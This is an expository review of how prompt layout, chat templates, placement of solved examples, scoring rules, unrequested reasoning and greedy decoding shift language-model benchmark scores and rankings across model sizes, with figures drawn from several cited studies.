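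When a larger model is compared with a smaller one, random rounding noise doesn't favor either on average, but it makes the gap between their scores less certain. If the noise gives each score a standard deviation of 5 points, the gap has a standard deviation of about 7 points. A provider's coarser number format or wrong chat template could instead lower the larger model's score every time. Repeating the greedy run at the same provider wouldn't reveal that error, even if the scores agreed closely.

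## How far do small changes in a bare prompt move scores and rankings?

Changing a colon, a capital letter or the wording of an instruction usually moves a model's accuracy by a few points. Occasionally it moves accuracy by tens of points and changes which of two models scores higher. In the most detailed recent test, most pairs of models kept their order, and one model accounted for nearly all the reversals.

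Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, wrote the same prompts in many equivalent layouts. They varied the separators, spaces, line breaks, capital letters and option numbering, and kept the questions and solved examples fixed. Across 53 tasks, the largest difference between two layouts for LLaMA-2-13B was 76 points. One task was to label the kind of stereotype in a short passage, with four labels to choose from. Removing two colons raised the accuracy of LLaMA-2-7B from almost nothing to over 80%:

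| | With colons | Without colons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First line | `passage:[text]` | `passage [text]` |
| Second line | `answer:` | `answer` |
| Accuracy | 4.3% | 82.6% |

Random guessing would give 25% accuracy. The evaluators took the most probable of the four labels as the answer, so badly formatted output can't explain the 4.3% accuracy. With the colons in place, the model must have given a wrong label the highest probability nearly every time. On another task, adding a space after each "::" raised accuracy from 7.6% to 63.8%.

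How well a layout worked for one model only weakly predicted how well it worked for another, so an evaluator who uses one layout for all models favors some of them by accident. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least 2 points under one layout, it had a 14% chance of trailing by at least 2 points under a different one. Increasing model size did not remove the problem. For a compressed version of the 70B model, the median difference between the best and worst of 320 layouts was 17 points per task.

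These are differences between the best and worst layouts, and they grow with the number of layouts tried. A single small change had a smaller effect. In tests by Sclar and colleagues, 11% of such changes moved accuracy by 5 points or more when answers were scored by probability, and 24% did when the output had to begin with the exact answer.

Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) found in *When Benchmarks are Targets* that changing the order of the answer options or the method of selecting an answer moved models by up to eight places on a leaderboard.

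Later instruction-tuned models have the same weakness. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, tried 30 characters as separators between the solved examples in a prompt. The difference between the best and worst character on MMLU was 18 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 24 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29 for Gemma-2-9B, and any of the three models could rank first, depending on the character. On CommonsenseQA, the difference was 29 points for the 8B version of Llama-3.1 and 40 for the 70B version. Ordinary separators such as "#" and "&" caused large changes, as did ones few evaluators would use, such as a question mark. A line break worked well, and telling Qwen2.5-7B which character separated the examples raised its MMLU score by 14 points.

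### Fifteen models under 32 prompts

In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) tested whether such changes reverse comparisons between models. They used 15 instruction-tuned models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters from the Qwen2, Qwen2.5, SmolLM2, Falcon3 and Llama-3.2 families, all from 2024. The main test was 2,365 four-option questions from ARC-Easy, the easier counterpart of ARC-Challenge. They also tested 11 of the models on HellaSwag, MMLU and OpenBookQA.

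Each model answered every question under 16 configurations, which combined four wordings of the instructions with four orders of the options. It then answered them all again with two solved examples in the prompt. The answer was the option letter with the largest logit after a prompt in the model's own chat template, so decoding and answer extraction did not affect the results.

With 105 pairs of models on ARC-Easy and 55 on each of the other benchmarks, there were 270 comparisons. In 16 of them, one model was clearly ahead without examples and the other was clearly ahead with two. Llama-3.2-3B was part of 15 of these reversals, including four on ARC-Easy:

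| Llama-3.2-3B's lead over | No examples | Two examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-1.5B | +3.8 | −16.6 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | +12.0 | −7.4 |
| Falcon3-1B | +13.3 | −9.5 |
| Falcon3-3B | +2.0 | −19.9 |

Adding the examples lowered Llama-3.2-3B's average accuracy from 88.5% to 67.7%. Qwen2-1.5B stayed between 84% and 85%, so Llama's drop accounts for almost all of the 20.4-point interaction between the two models. Someone who saw only the scores with examples could mistake the result for inverse scaling, since a 1-billion-parameter model beat a 3-billion-parameter one by 9.5 points. In the remaining reversal, between two models of equal size, Qwen2.5-0.5B led its predecessor Qwen2-0.5B by 6.1 points without examples and trailed it by 6.9 with them.

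Within the Qwen2.5 family, sensitivity to the prompt fell quickly as model size increased. Across all 32 prompts, accuracy varied by 26 points for the 0.5B model, 4 for the 1.5B, 1.5 for the 3B and 1.1 for the 7B. The larger models score close to 100%, which leaves them less room to vary, but that doesn't fully explain the difference, because the range in log odds is also smaller for the 7B model (about 0.3) than for the 0.5B (at least 1.0). The measured gap between the smallest Qwen2.5 model and the others therefore depends heavily on the prompt, mostly because the smallest model's score changes. The Llama-3.2 models did not follow this pattern, with accuracy varying by 45 points for the 1B version and 52 for the 3B.

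The change that most affected accuracy also differed between models of the same size. The number of examples explained 73% of the variance in Qwen2.5-0.5B's accuracy, while the wording explained 71% of the variance in Qwen2-0.5B's. Option order explained almost none of the variance in either model. It explained more than a quarter in only four models, and their accuracy varied by 4 points or less.

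### Where the solved examples sit

The drop in Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy came from the placement of the examples, not from having examples at all. Li and Ni had written both examples into the user's message, directly before the question. For four models they repeated the ARC-Easy test with the same examples as an earlier conversation, in which the user asks each example question and the assistant replies with a letter. The accuracies below are averages over the four wordings, with the options in their original order:

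| | No examples | Examples in the user's message | Examples as earlier turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.2% | 66.9% | 89.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 63.3% | 33.5% | 73.1% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 68.4% | 53.6% | 73.2% |
| Falcon3-3B | 86.4% | 87.8% | 88.0% |
| Gap, Llama 3B and 1B | 24.9 | 33.4 | 16.3 |

When the examples were presented as earlier turns in the conversation, Llama-3.2-3B's score rose from 67% to 89%. It again led Falcon3-3B, by 1.4 points, close to its 1.8-point lead without examples. The other models that had overtaken Llama-3.2-3B were not tested with this format, but at least some of those reversals would probably disappear too, because Llama-3.2-3B's drop had caused them.

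The effect of placement also depended on the wording. Putting the examples in the user's message lowered Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy by 10 to 12 points under three wordings, and by 51 points, to 37%, under the fourth. An evaluator who tried only one of the first three wordings would have seen a drop of at most 12 points.

The gap between the larger and smaller Llama models was 24.9 points without examples, 33.4 points with examples in the user's message, and 16.3 points with examples as earlier turns. In log odds, the gaps were 1.47, 1.39, and 1.14. The first two are about the same, so the increase from 24.9 to 33.4 points comes from the percentage scale. The gap was smaller with examples as earlier turns because the 1B model benefited more from them.

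One plausible reason for the effect is that examples given as earlier turns put the answer letters in the assistant's turn, where the model has to put its own. When the examples are in the user's message instead, the model has to infer that it should continue the pattern after the template's markers. Su and colleagues also put their examples in the user's message, which may account for some of the sensitivity to separators that they measured.

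### Naming a winner only when the settings agree

Averaging over prompts, a common remedy for prompt sensitivity, can hide a reversal in ranking. Qwen2-1.5B led Llama-3.2-3B by an average of 6.4 points over all 32 prompts, although it trailed when the prompts had no examples. Li and Ni therefore average over wording and option order, which are rarely mentioned in published results. They keep the number of examples separate because people report it as part of the result, as in "two-shot accuracy".

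For two models A and B and one setting, let $d_i$ be the share of the 16 configurations in which A answers question *i* correctly minus the share in which B does. The estimated gap is the mean of $d_i$ over all *N* questions, and its interval is

$$\bar{d} \pm q\,\frac{\mathrm{sd}(d_i)}{\sqrt{N}}$$

An ordinary 95% interval uses *q* = 1.96. ARC-Easy has 105 model pairs in two settings, so several of the 210 intervals would miss the true gap by chance. Li and Ni simulate 210 gaps with the same correlations as the real ones and record the largest error in each simulation. This gives *q* = 3.51, at which all 210 intervals should be correct at once about 95% of the time. For the two 0.5B Qwen models, the interval without examples widens from about ±1.3 points to ±2.3.

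The rule names a winner only if the intervals in both settings exclude zero on the same side:

| Outcome | Pairs | Example from ARC-Easy | No examples | Two examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same winner in both settings | 221 | Qwen2.5-1.5B minus Qwen2-1.5B | +4.6 | +3.6 |
| Different winners | 16 | Qwen2.5-0.5B minus Qwen2-0.5B | +6.1 | −6.9 |
| No winner named | 33 | Qwen2.5-1.5B minus Falcon3-3B | +2.8 | +0.4 |

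Averaging the two settings before comparing produced a winner for 254 pairs, including 15 of the 16 that reversed. To check for false winners, Li and Ni also compared each model with itself, using half of its configurations on each side. One half won in 18.7% of cases with averaging and in 3.6% under the stricter rule.

The stricter rule finds fewer real differences than the averaged comparison. In simulated benchmarks where the same model was truly better in both settings, the stricter rule gave the right answer for 89.5% of pairs, while the averaged comparison named a winner for nearly all of them. When the true gaps were very small, the rates were 4.5% and 33.3%. In simulations where the order truly reversed, the stricter rule detected 68.3% of the reversals and named no winner for the rest, while the averaged comparison wrongly named a single winner for 64.6% of the reversals. An evaluator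 comparing two similar models will therefore often get no answer from the stricter rule, which doesn't mean the models are equal.

The named winners mostly stayed the same under new wordings. Li and Ni wrote four new wordings after the analysis, and only one of the 93 winners on ARC-Easy changed. Complete rankings were less stable. Li and Ni used two of the original wordings to work out a range of possible ranks for every model. The ranges were all correct for the other two wordings in at most two of six attempts.

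The rule's statistical guarantee covers only the prompts in the test. It also depends on which settings the evaluator treats as separate. The follow-up test showed that "two examples" covered more than one setting, because the placement of the examples could change Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy by more than 50 points under one wording. If Li and Ni had given the examples as earlier turns from the start, they would probably have found fewer reversals.

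### Chat templates and model size

Chat templates can differ even within one model family, although giving each model its own template is the usual way to treat models equally. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) found such a difference among four sizes of Gemma 4. When the built-in reasoning mode is off, the templates for the 12B and 31B models add an empty reasoning section before the reply, but those for the two smaller models, with 2.3 and 4.5 billion effective parameters, do not. The part of the prompt that opens the model's reply is therefore 14 tokens long for the larger models and 10 for the smaller ones.

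No choice of template makes this comparison fully equal. Small and large models receive different input if each gets its own template, but giving all four the larger models' template adds an opening that was not part of the smaller models' instruction tuning. Tabacof and Joglekar kept each model's own template because they expected the alternative to do more harm. They did not measure how the four extra tokens affect scores, so the tokens are only a possible source of score differences between the small and large models.

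Leaving out the template altogether, as the LM Evaluation Harness does by default, can have very large effects. Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, tested six models on 200 mathematics questions each, with one solved example in the prompt:

| | No template | Template | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.0% | 1.0% | −39.0 |
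| Qwen3-8B | 34.0% | 33.5% | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.0% | 36.5% | −7.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.0% | 20.0% | −2.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20.5% | 2.5% | −18.0 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 22.5% | 7.0% | −15.5 |

All six models scored lower with the template, although their developers had tuned them to use one. Qwen3-32B scored 6 points higher than Qwen3-8B without the template and 32.5 points lower with it. This is not evidence that templates harm large models in general, because the prompt asked for only a boxed final answer and the evaluators stopped each reply after 50 tokens. Even without the template, Qwen3-32B often began to reason and reached that limit before answering. With the template, it probably did so almost every time. The evaluators also took the 8B model's template setup from another team's code and prepared the 32B model's separately, so size was not the only difference between the two.

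In *The Powerless Noise* (2026), the effect of the template changed direction with the rest of the prompt. The paper examines an earlier finding that adding random, irrelevant documents to a prompt can help a model answer questions. These are its results for Llama 3:

| | No documents | 14 random documents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No template | 14.6% | 67.9% |
| Template | 67.5% | 35.2% |
| Template and a higher output limit | 77.7% | 80.8% |

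The random documents seem to raise accuracy by 53 points without the template and to lower it by 32 points when the template is used. When the model had both the template and room to finish its replies, the documents made only a 3-point difference. The template raised accuracy a great deal when there were no documents, and much of the harm it seemed to do when there were documents came from the output limit. Evaluators who compare scores with and without a template therefore need to check that the replies are complete in both cases.

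### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring?

All but one of the reversals that Li and Ni found involved Llama-3.2-3B, which was in only 44 of their 270 comparisons. Falcon3-3B scored nearly the same whether the prompt had no examples, examples in the user's message, or examples as earlier turns. Prompt sensitivity is thus a large problem for some models but a small one for many others, and an evaluator can't tell from a model's size how sensitive it is.

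Some reported sensitivity also comes from the way evaluators score answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 differently worded prompts and greedy decoding. They scored the multiple-choice benchmarks both by comparing the probabilities of the options and by having a second language model judge whether the tested model's written answer matched the correct one.

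On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the prompts under probability scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The order of the models became more stable too. The table gives the average rank correlation between pairs of prompts, which is 1 if the models come in the same order under both:

| | Scoring by rule | Scoring by judge |
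| --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-Challenge, four open models | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenBookQA, four open models | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond, four open models | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| MATH, all seven models | 0.96 | 0.96 |

On MATH, the rules account for different ways of writing the same formula, and they gave rankings as stable as the judge's, so a judge is unnecessary if the rules are good enough. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the order of the models still changed considerably between prompts when the judge scored the answers, though a correlation over four models is a coarse measure.

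Very strict scoring rules can also make accuracy vary with model size for reasons unrelated to knowledge. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) counts a multiple-choice reply as correct only if it is exactly the option's label. With the labels A to D, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters scored 13% and one with 7 billion scored 70%. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 29%, while one with 3 billion scored 56%. The 14-billion-parameter Phi-3 scored 0%. Guessing a valid letter at random would give 25%, so the lowest scores mainly measure a failure to reply with the label alone.

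Hua and colleagues conclude that scoring methods may account for more of the reported sensitivity than the models themselves do. This fits their multiple-choice results but doesn't establish why Llama-3.2-3B lost accuracy. Li and Ni also compared the probabilities of option letters, so the model might have lost less accuracy if it had written out its answers, but we can't tell from their test.

Even with better scoring, some variation remained because the model's answers changed with the prompt. Hua and colleagues had people check the replies to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 prompts. The replies were all correct or all wrong for 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions and 52% of the GPQA Diamond questions. For the other questions, the wording changed whether the model was right, but on ARC-Challenge the gains and losses nearly cancelled out in the average.

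## Do models reason when the prompt does not ask them to?

Instruction-tuned models often write out their reasoning even when the prompt asks for only the answer. How often they do this varies by model, from almost never to always, and also depends on the type of question and the wording of the request. The same prompt can therefore measure one model's accuracy when it answers directly and another's when it answers after several lines of reasoning.

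Ariel and colleagues ran the most detailed study of this question. They tested 29 open instruction-tuned models with up to 35 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families. The main benchmarks were GSM8K, the 398 problems in MATH-500 with numeric answers, and 25 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of logic and language puzzles. They held back a fourth benchmark, HotpotQA, to check their findings after the other analyses were complete. Its questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages.

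Every model answered every question under 24 randomly drawn prompt templates. Decoding was greedy, and any built-in reasoning mode was turned off. The whole experiment was repeated on six more models, the largest with 675 billion parameters. Qwen4-Max, a commercial model from Alibaba, was tested the same way on a smaller set of questions.

### One question, three kinds of answer

The competition problem mentioned earlier, which drew replies of three different lengths from one model, comes from MATH-500. It asks, in effect, by what number to multiply 10 in order to divide it by 2/3. The answer is 3/2. Qwen3-30B-A3B replied to it in three conditions:

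| Condition | Instruction | Reply | Tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain-of-thought | "Let's think step by step." | Works through the problem, then 3/2 | 218 |
| Requested baseline | "Give only the final answer, without any working." | Explains the rule for dividing by a fraction, then 3/2 | 84 |
| Forced baseline | The same, with the start of the answer already written | 10 × 3/2 | 12 |

The forced answer is wrong because it gives the whole product instead of the multiplier. The requested answer is right, but the model wrote out its working despite the instruction not to. An evaluator who reads only the final answer would think the model had solved the problem without any working.

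In many published comparisons between a prompting strategy and a direct answer, nothing stopped the model from reasoning in the direct answer. Ariel and colleagues found this problem in 16 of the 20 comparisons they examined.

### How often it happens

Ariel and colleagues measure this by counting tokens instead of reading every reply. They define *w* as the share of a model's requested answers that run past 16 tokens, the limit in the forced baseline. The average *w* was 43% on both mathematics benchmarks and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K it ranged from 0% for some models to 100% for others.

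A long answer doesn't always contain reasoning, since a model may just restate the question. A language model checked 2,525 of the answers for at least one step that wasn't in the question. It found such a step in 68% of the long answers on MATH-500, 63% on GSM8K and 44% on BIG-Bench Hard, but in at most 1% of the short ones. So *w* is an upper limit on how often a model reasons. On GSM8K, about 27% of all requested answers contained reasoning (63% of 43%).

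The wording of the request strongly affects *w*. On GSM8K, *w* was 100% when the prompt gave no instruction about working and still 33% when it forbade showing any working under any circumstances. Ariel and colleagues also compared four ordinary wordings of the request. In every model whose *w* changed by at least 20 points between these wordings, requested accuracy rose with *w*. Average forced accuracy stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% under all six versions of the request.

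Solved examples that show only answers have the opposite effect. Five of them cut *w* on GSM8K from 44% to 4%, and average requested accuracy fell by 5.7 points. In the forced baseline, where the models had no room to reason, the same examples raised accuracy by 2.9 points. Requested accuracy therefore probably fell mainly because the models stopped showing their working, not because the examples confused them.

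Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, found the same habit in six models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They turned the built-in reasoning modes off, or to the lowest setting where a model had no off switch. Another model then judged whether each reply contained a visible step of inference:

| Type of answer | Reasoning mode off | Also told to give no reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
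| Yes or no | 5.2% | 0.1% |
| Multiple choice | 45.6% | 5.4% |
| Open-ended mathematics | 99.7% | 62.0% |

The type of answer a question calls for seems by itself to affect whether a model reasons visibly. When Lei and colleagues rewrote multiple-choice questions with numeric answers as yes-or-no questions, the share of Qwen3-32B's replies that showed inference fell from 87% to 37%, while its accuracy stayed at about 78%. When they removed the options instead, 90% of replies showed inference and accuracy fell to 53%.

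Banning reasoning also lowered accuracy. On the open-ended questions, the stricter instruction reduced it by about 15 points on average in the five models whose reasoning mode could be turned off completely. Starting the answer for the model reduced it far more, from an average of 83.8% to 32.8% on open-ended questions in the four models that allowed this. Some replies still contained reasoning, either inside the answer box or after it, because Lei and colleagues, unlike Ariel and colleagues, didn't stop the output after a few tokens.

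### What a bare prompt measures

A bare prompt neither asks for reasoning nor discourages it, so with an instruction-tuned model it often works much like a chain-of-thought prompt. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, gave three models from 2024 the GSM8K problems with nothing added, then with "Let's think step by step" at the start of the reply. All runs used greedy decoding:

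| Model | Problem only | Step by step | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | +2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.6% | 90.9% | +2.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3% | 81.4% | +14.1 |

The first two models reasoned anyway and had little to gain from being asked to. Llama-3.1-8B sometimes did too, but it could also give the answer first and explain it afterwards. When asked how much water is in a mixture of two drinks after a spill, it began with "16 liters", which is wrong, reached the correct figure of 15 in the long explanation that followed, and then returned to 16. Qwen2.5-7B's lead over Llama-3.1-8B was 21.3 points with the bare prompt and 9.5 with the request to reason, so more than half of the 21.3-point lead reflects how the two models respond to a bare prompt.

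*Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (2025) reports that small models also often write intermediate steps when asked a direct question, and that explicitly asking them to reason therefore adds little.

### Where the habit comes from

Training on worked solutions is the most likely reason that models reason without being asked. To test this, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B base on about 80,000 examples each in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*. They trained one copy only on short solutions and another on a mixture of short solutions and long reasoning, with a marker for each kind, as developers do for models with a reasoning switch. On MATH-500, the first copy wrote 430 tokens on average and scored 53.1%. The second, with its reasoning switched off, wrote 2,971 tokens and scored 77.4%, so the long examples had changed how it answered in both modes.

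Wang and colleagues also found reasoning in 92% to 100% of replies from three sizes of Qwen3 with the reasoning mode off. These figures show that turning the mode off doesn't prevent reasoning, but they are weaker evidence of what the models do without being asked to reason, because the prompt in their printed example asks for step-by-step reasoning.

Some base models reason without being asked even before instruction tuning. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models questions without a template. The Qwen2.5 models answered every question, while the Llama and DeepSeek models often continued the text in some other way and needed a template to answer reliably. Liu and colleagues hypothesize that Qwen's developers included questions joined to their answers in the pretraining text. The developers did use question-and-answer data at that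 stage for the mathematical versions.

For those versions, the bare question worked best. These are MATH-500 scores with greedy decoding:

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Size gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question only | 69.0% | 61.8% | 7.2 |
| Four solved examples | 61.6% | 50.4% | 11.2 |
| Qwen's template, asks for step-by-step reasoning | 50.6% | 33.0% | 17.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1's template, asks for thinking first | 0.0% | 21.2% | −21.2 |

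Both templates ask for reasoning and both lowered accuracy, so asking a model to reason can make it less accurate when the request comes in an unfamiliar form. The gap between the two sizes ranged from 18 points in favour of the larger model to 21 against it. The larger model scores 69% on the bare questions, so it plainly has the mathematical ability, and the last row should not be read as inverse scaling. The smaller model is no more stable across setups, and scored only 9% to 13% on MATH problems in Fan's greedy runs, described earlier.

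### Correcting for unrequested reasoning

The chain-of-thought gain is a model's accuracy with chain-of-thought minus its accuracy in one of the baselines. If the model reasons in the requested baseline, this gain looks smaller because the baseline accuracy already includes some of the benefit of reasoning.

Ariel and colleagues estimate the size of this effect from *w*. Let *C* be accuracy with chain-of-thought, *F* accuracy in the forced baseline and *R* accuracy in the requested one. If a model's long requested answers score like chain-of-thought answers and its short ones score like forced answers, then

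$$R = wC + (1-w)F$$

and the gain over the requested baseline is

$$C - R = (1-w)(C-F)$$

Qwen4-Max is a good test because it reasons so often. It gave long answers to 79% of the MATH-500 questions, and all 80 of its sampled long answers to mathematics questions contained a reasoning step. Written reasoning raised its accuracy by 16.0 points over the forced baseline. The formula predicts a gain of 0.21 × 16.0, or about 3.4 points, over the requested baseline, and the observed gain was 2.7 (95% interval 1.5 to 3.9). Measured only against the requested baseline, written reasoning would seem to help this model very little.

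The correction is less reliable for other models and benchmarks. To check it, Ariel and colleagues ranked the models by their gain over the requested baseline and tried to recover that order from the forced-baseline gains. The table counts the pairs of models that came out in the wrong order. Strict scoring accepts only answers in the required box, and content scoring also accepts a correct answer in another format:

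| Benchmark and scoring | Pairs | Wrong order, uncorrected | Wrong order, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500, strict | 406 | 84 | 24 |
| GSM8K, strict | 406 | 83 | 48 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, content | 378 | 85 | 47 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, strict | 378 | 68 | 70 |
| HotpotQA, content | 406 | 84 | 88 |

On HotpotQA, the correction fails because many answers are long names. Only 20% of the long answers contained reasoning. On BIG-Bench Hard with strict scoring, much of the difference between the baselines comes from short answers that lack the required box, and *w* doesn't account for these. On GSM8K, the 16-token cutoff seems too low. With a 32-token cutoff, the corrected gains put only 21 pairs in the wrong order.

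The formula's assumption that unrequested reasoning helps as much as requested reasoning is also only roughly right. When models answered MATH-500 questions at length without being asked to reason, they were right 38.0% of the time. On the same questions, they scored 17.7% in the forced baseline and 46.9% with chain-of-thought. Unrequested reasoning thus gave about 70% of the benefit of requested reasoning.

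The forced baseline also has problems. One of the added models, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, almost never gave a long answer on GSM8K, so the formula predicts nearly equal accuracy in the two baselines. But the model scored 40.2% when asked for the answer and 51.2% when the evaluator began the answer for it. Starting the reply evidently changed how this model answered, for reasons unrelated to visible reasoning. So Ariel and colleagues don't treat either baseline as a pure measure of ability without reasoning, and they recommend using the one that matches how people will run the model.

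A mismatched baseline can lead to a worse choice of models. Suppose a team can use chain-of-thought for only a third of its models and will ask the others for the answer alone. On MATH-500, choosing that third by forced-baseline gains instead of requested-baseline gains lowered accuracy by 13.1 points per chosen model. The opposite mistake lowered it by 2.4 to 3.0 points on the three main benchmarks. Multiplying the forced-baseline gains by 1 − *w* recovered most of the loss on both mathematics benchmarks, where 50 questions per model were enough to estimate *w*.

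### What this does to comparisons between sizes

When two models differ in size, the difference between their chain-of-thought gains is the interaction between size and setting (reasoning or answering directly). When Ariel and colleagues switched baselines, the sign of this difference changed for 20% of model pairs on GSM8K, 21% on MATH-500 and 18% on BIG-Bench Hard. Changing the template while keeping the baseline changed it for only 4% to 8% of pairs.

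An influential claim from 2022 holds that larger models gain more from chain-of-thought. Ariel and colleagues tested it on eight series of models, each from one family and generation, and counted the series in which the gain rose with size:

| Benchmark | Requested baseline | Forced baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| MATH-500 | 7 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

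The requested baseline strengthens the evidence for the claim on MATH-500 but weakens it on BIG-Bench Hard. A difference of two or three series out of eight is also weak evidence of a general pattern.

Two of the added models show how such a reversal happens. On MATH-500, Ministral 3 14B gained 51.6 points over its requested baseline and Ministral 3 8B gained 47.9, so the larger model seemed to benefit more. Over the forced baseline, the gains were 57.1 and 59.4, so the smaller model gained more. The two models gave long answers about equally often (34% and 31%), so counting those answers wouldn't have revealed that they raised the smaller model's requested accuracy by about 11 points and the larger one's by about 6.

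The choice of baseline also changed how gain related to accuracy across the whole panel. On MATH-500, each extra point of forced accuracy went with 1.07 points more gain over the forced baseline. With the requested baseline, the corresponding figure was 0.03. Strong models therefore appear to benefit much more from reasoning than weak ones when measured against forced answers, but about equally when measured against requested answers. This doesn't contradict the results for the model series, because the panel mixes generations, and a newer small model can be stronger than an older large one.

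*w* does not rise or fall steadily with model size, which makes the distortion harder to predict. In Llama 3.1, *w* rose from 27% at 8 billion parameters to 41% at 70 billion on GSM8K, but fell from 11% to 8% on MATH-500. In the Mistral 3 family, it stayed below 3% on GSM8K at all three sizes. Lei and colleagues found no steady trend in Qwen3 either. On the humanities questions in MMLU with the reasoning mode off, the 4-billion-parameter model showed visible inference in 57% of its answers, the 32-billion one in 4% and the 235-billion one in 50%.

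The accuracy gap between small and large models depends heavily on how much the models reason. The figures below come from the smallest and largest Mistral 3 models, with 8.9 billion and 675 billion parameters. They use content scoring because strict scoring would have rejected many correct answers from some of the added models for their formatting.

| | Forced | Requested | Chain-of-thought |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
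| GSM8K, Mistral Large 3 | 56.2% | 56.5% | 96.8% |
| GSM8K, Ministral 3 8B | 24.3% | 24.0% | 94.4% |
| Gap | 31.9 | 32.5 | 2.4 |
| MATH-500, Mistral Large 3 | 43.9% | 49.5% | 90.4% |
| MATH-500, Ministral 3 8B | 22.1% | 33.6% | 81.5% |
| Gap | 21.8 | 15.9 | 8.9 |

On GSM8K, the larger model led by about 32 points when both models answered directly and by 2.4 when both reasoned. The percentage scale exaggerates this change because both scored close to 100% with reasoning, but the gap also shrinks in log odds, from 1.39 to 0.58. The larger model is much better at solving grade-school problems without written working, but the 32-point gap is a poor guide to how the two would compare in ordinary use, because the smaller model almost catches up when both write out their working.

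On MATH-500, the requested gap was 6 points smaller than the forced gap. The smaller model gave long answers to 31% of the questions and the larger model to 11%, so unrequested reasoning helped the smaller model more.

The distortion is larger when comparing models from different families. In the forced baseline on GSM8K, Mistral Large 3 scored 56.2% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 34.5%. Their requested accuracies were almost identical, at 56.5% and 56.4%, but the Llama model gave long answers to 41% of the questions and the Mistral model to almost none.

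### Reasoning that greedy decoding leaves out

Older base models seldom reasoned unless the prompt asked them to, partly because of greedy decoding. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, Wang and Zhou (2024) gave base models a bare prompt consisting of "Q:", the question and "A:". They then looked at how the reply continued when it began with a less probable token.

One GSM8K problem is about 16 glasses that cost $5 each, except that every second glass costs 60% of that price. The correct total is $64. Google's PaLM-2 Large, a closed model, gave these replies among others:

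| Rank of the first token | Reply | Answer | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (greedy) | The amount alone | $60 | 0.029 |
| 2 | The amount alone | $60 | 0.058 |
| 8 | One sentence, no working | $60 | 0.032 |
| 10 | Full price of 16 glasses, minus the discount on 8 | $64 | 0.994 |

The model could solve the problem, but only after an opening that greedy decoding would never choose. The margin in the last column measures how firmly the model settled on its answer. For an answer of *n* tokens, it is the average difference between the probabilities of the top two candidates at each token:

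$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(p_t^{(1)} - p_t^{(2)}\right)$$

Replies that contained reasoning usually had a much larger margin. Wang and Zhou built a method on this called CoT-decoding. It starts one reply from each of the ten most probable first tokens, continues each greedily, and keeps the reply with the largest margin. Among the first 100 GSM8K questions, 88% of the replies it kept contained reasoning. The full GSM8K results were:

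| Method | Mistral-7B | PaLM-2 Large |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bare prompt, greedy | 9.9% | 34.8% |
| Bare prompt, majority vote over ten samples | 12.9% | 40.6% |
| Bare prompt, CoT-decoding | 25.1% | 63.2% |
| Request to reason step by step, greedy | 17.5% | 75.1% |

The combination of a bare prompt and greedy decoding hid the models' reasoning. With a bare prompt, the most probable opening was a direct answer, and greedy decoding always chose it. When the prompt asked for reasoning, a different opening became the most probable, so greedy decoding produced the reasoning steps.

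Ordinary sampling doesn't solve the problem. At temperature 0.7, Mistral-7B scored 7.5%, below its greedy score. Wang and Zhou explain that the model tended so strongly to answer directly that samples rarely began any other way. Suppose a direct answer has a 95% probability at the first token and a single opening that leads to reasoning has 5%. A temperature of 0.7 widens the gap between these probabilities, so the reasoning opening would appear in only about 1.5% of samples.

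Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GCoT-Decoding*, found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B, a later model (2024). On GSM8K, it scored 17.9% with greedy decoding, 13.1% at temperature 0.7 and 36.3% with CoT-decoding. It scored 41.7% with their own version of CoT-decoding, which tries first tokens further down the ranking and can also branch later in the reply.

Greedy decoding can also hide differences between model sizes. Wang and Zhou asked PaLM-2 models of several sizes whether celebrities were born in an even or odd year. Accuracy stayed flat as the models grew when they used greedy decoding, but with CoT-decoding the larger models first recalled the year and then answered almost perfectly.

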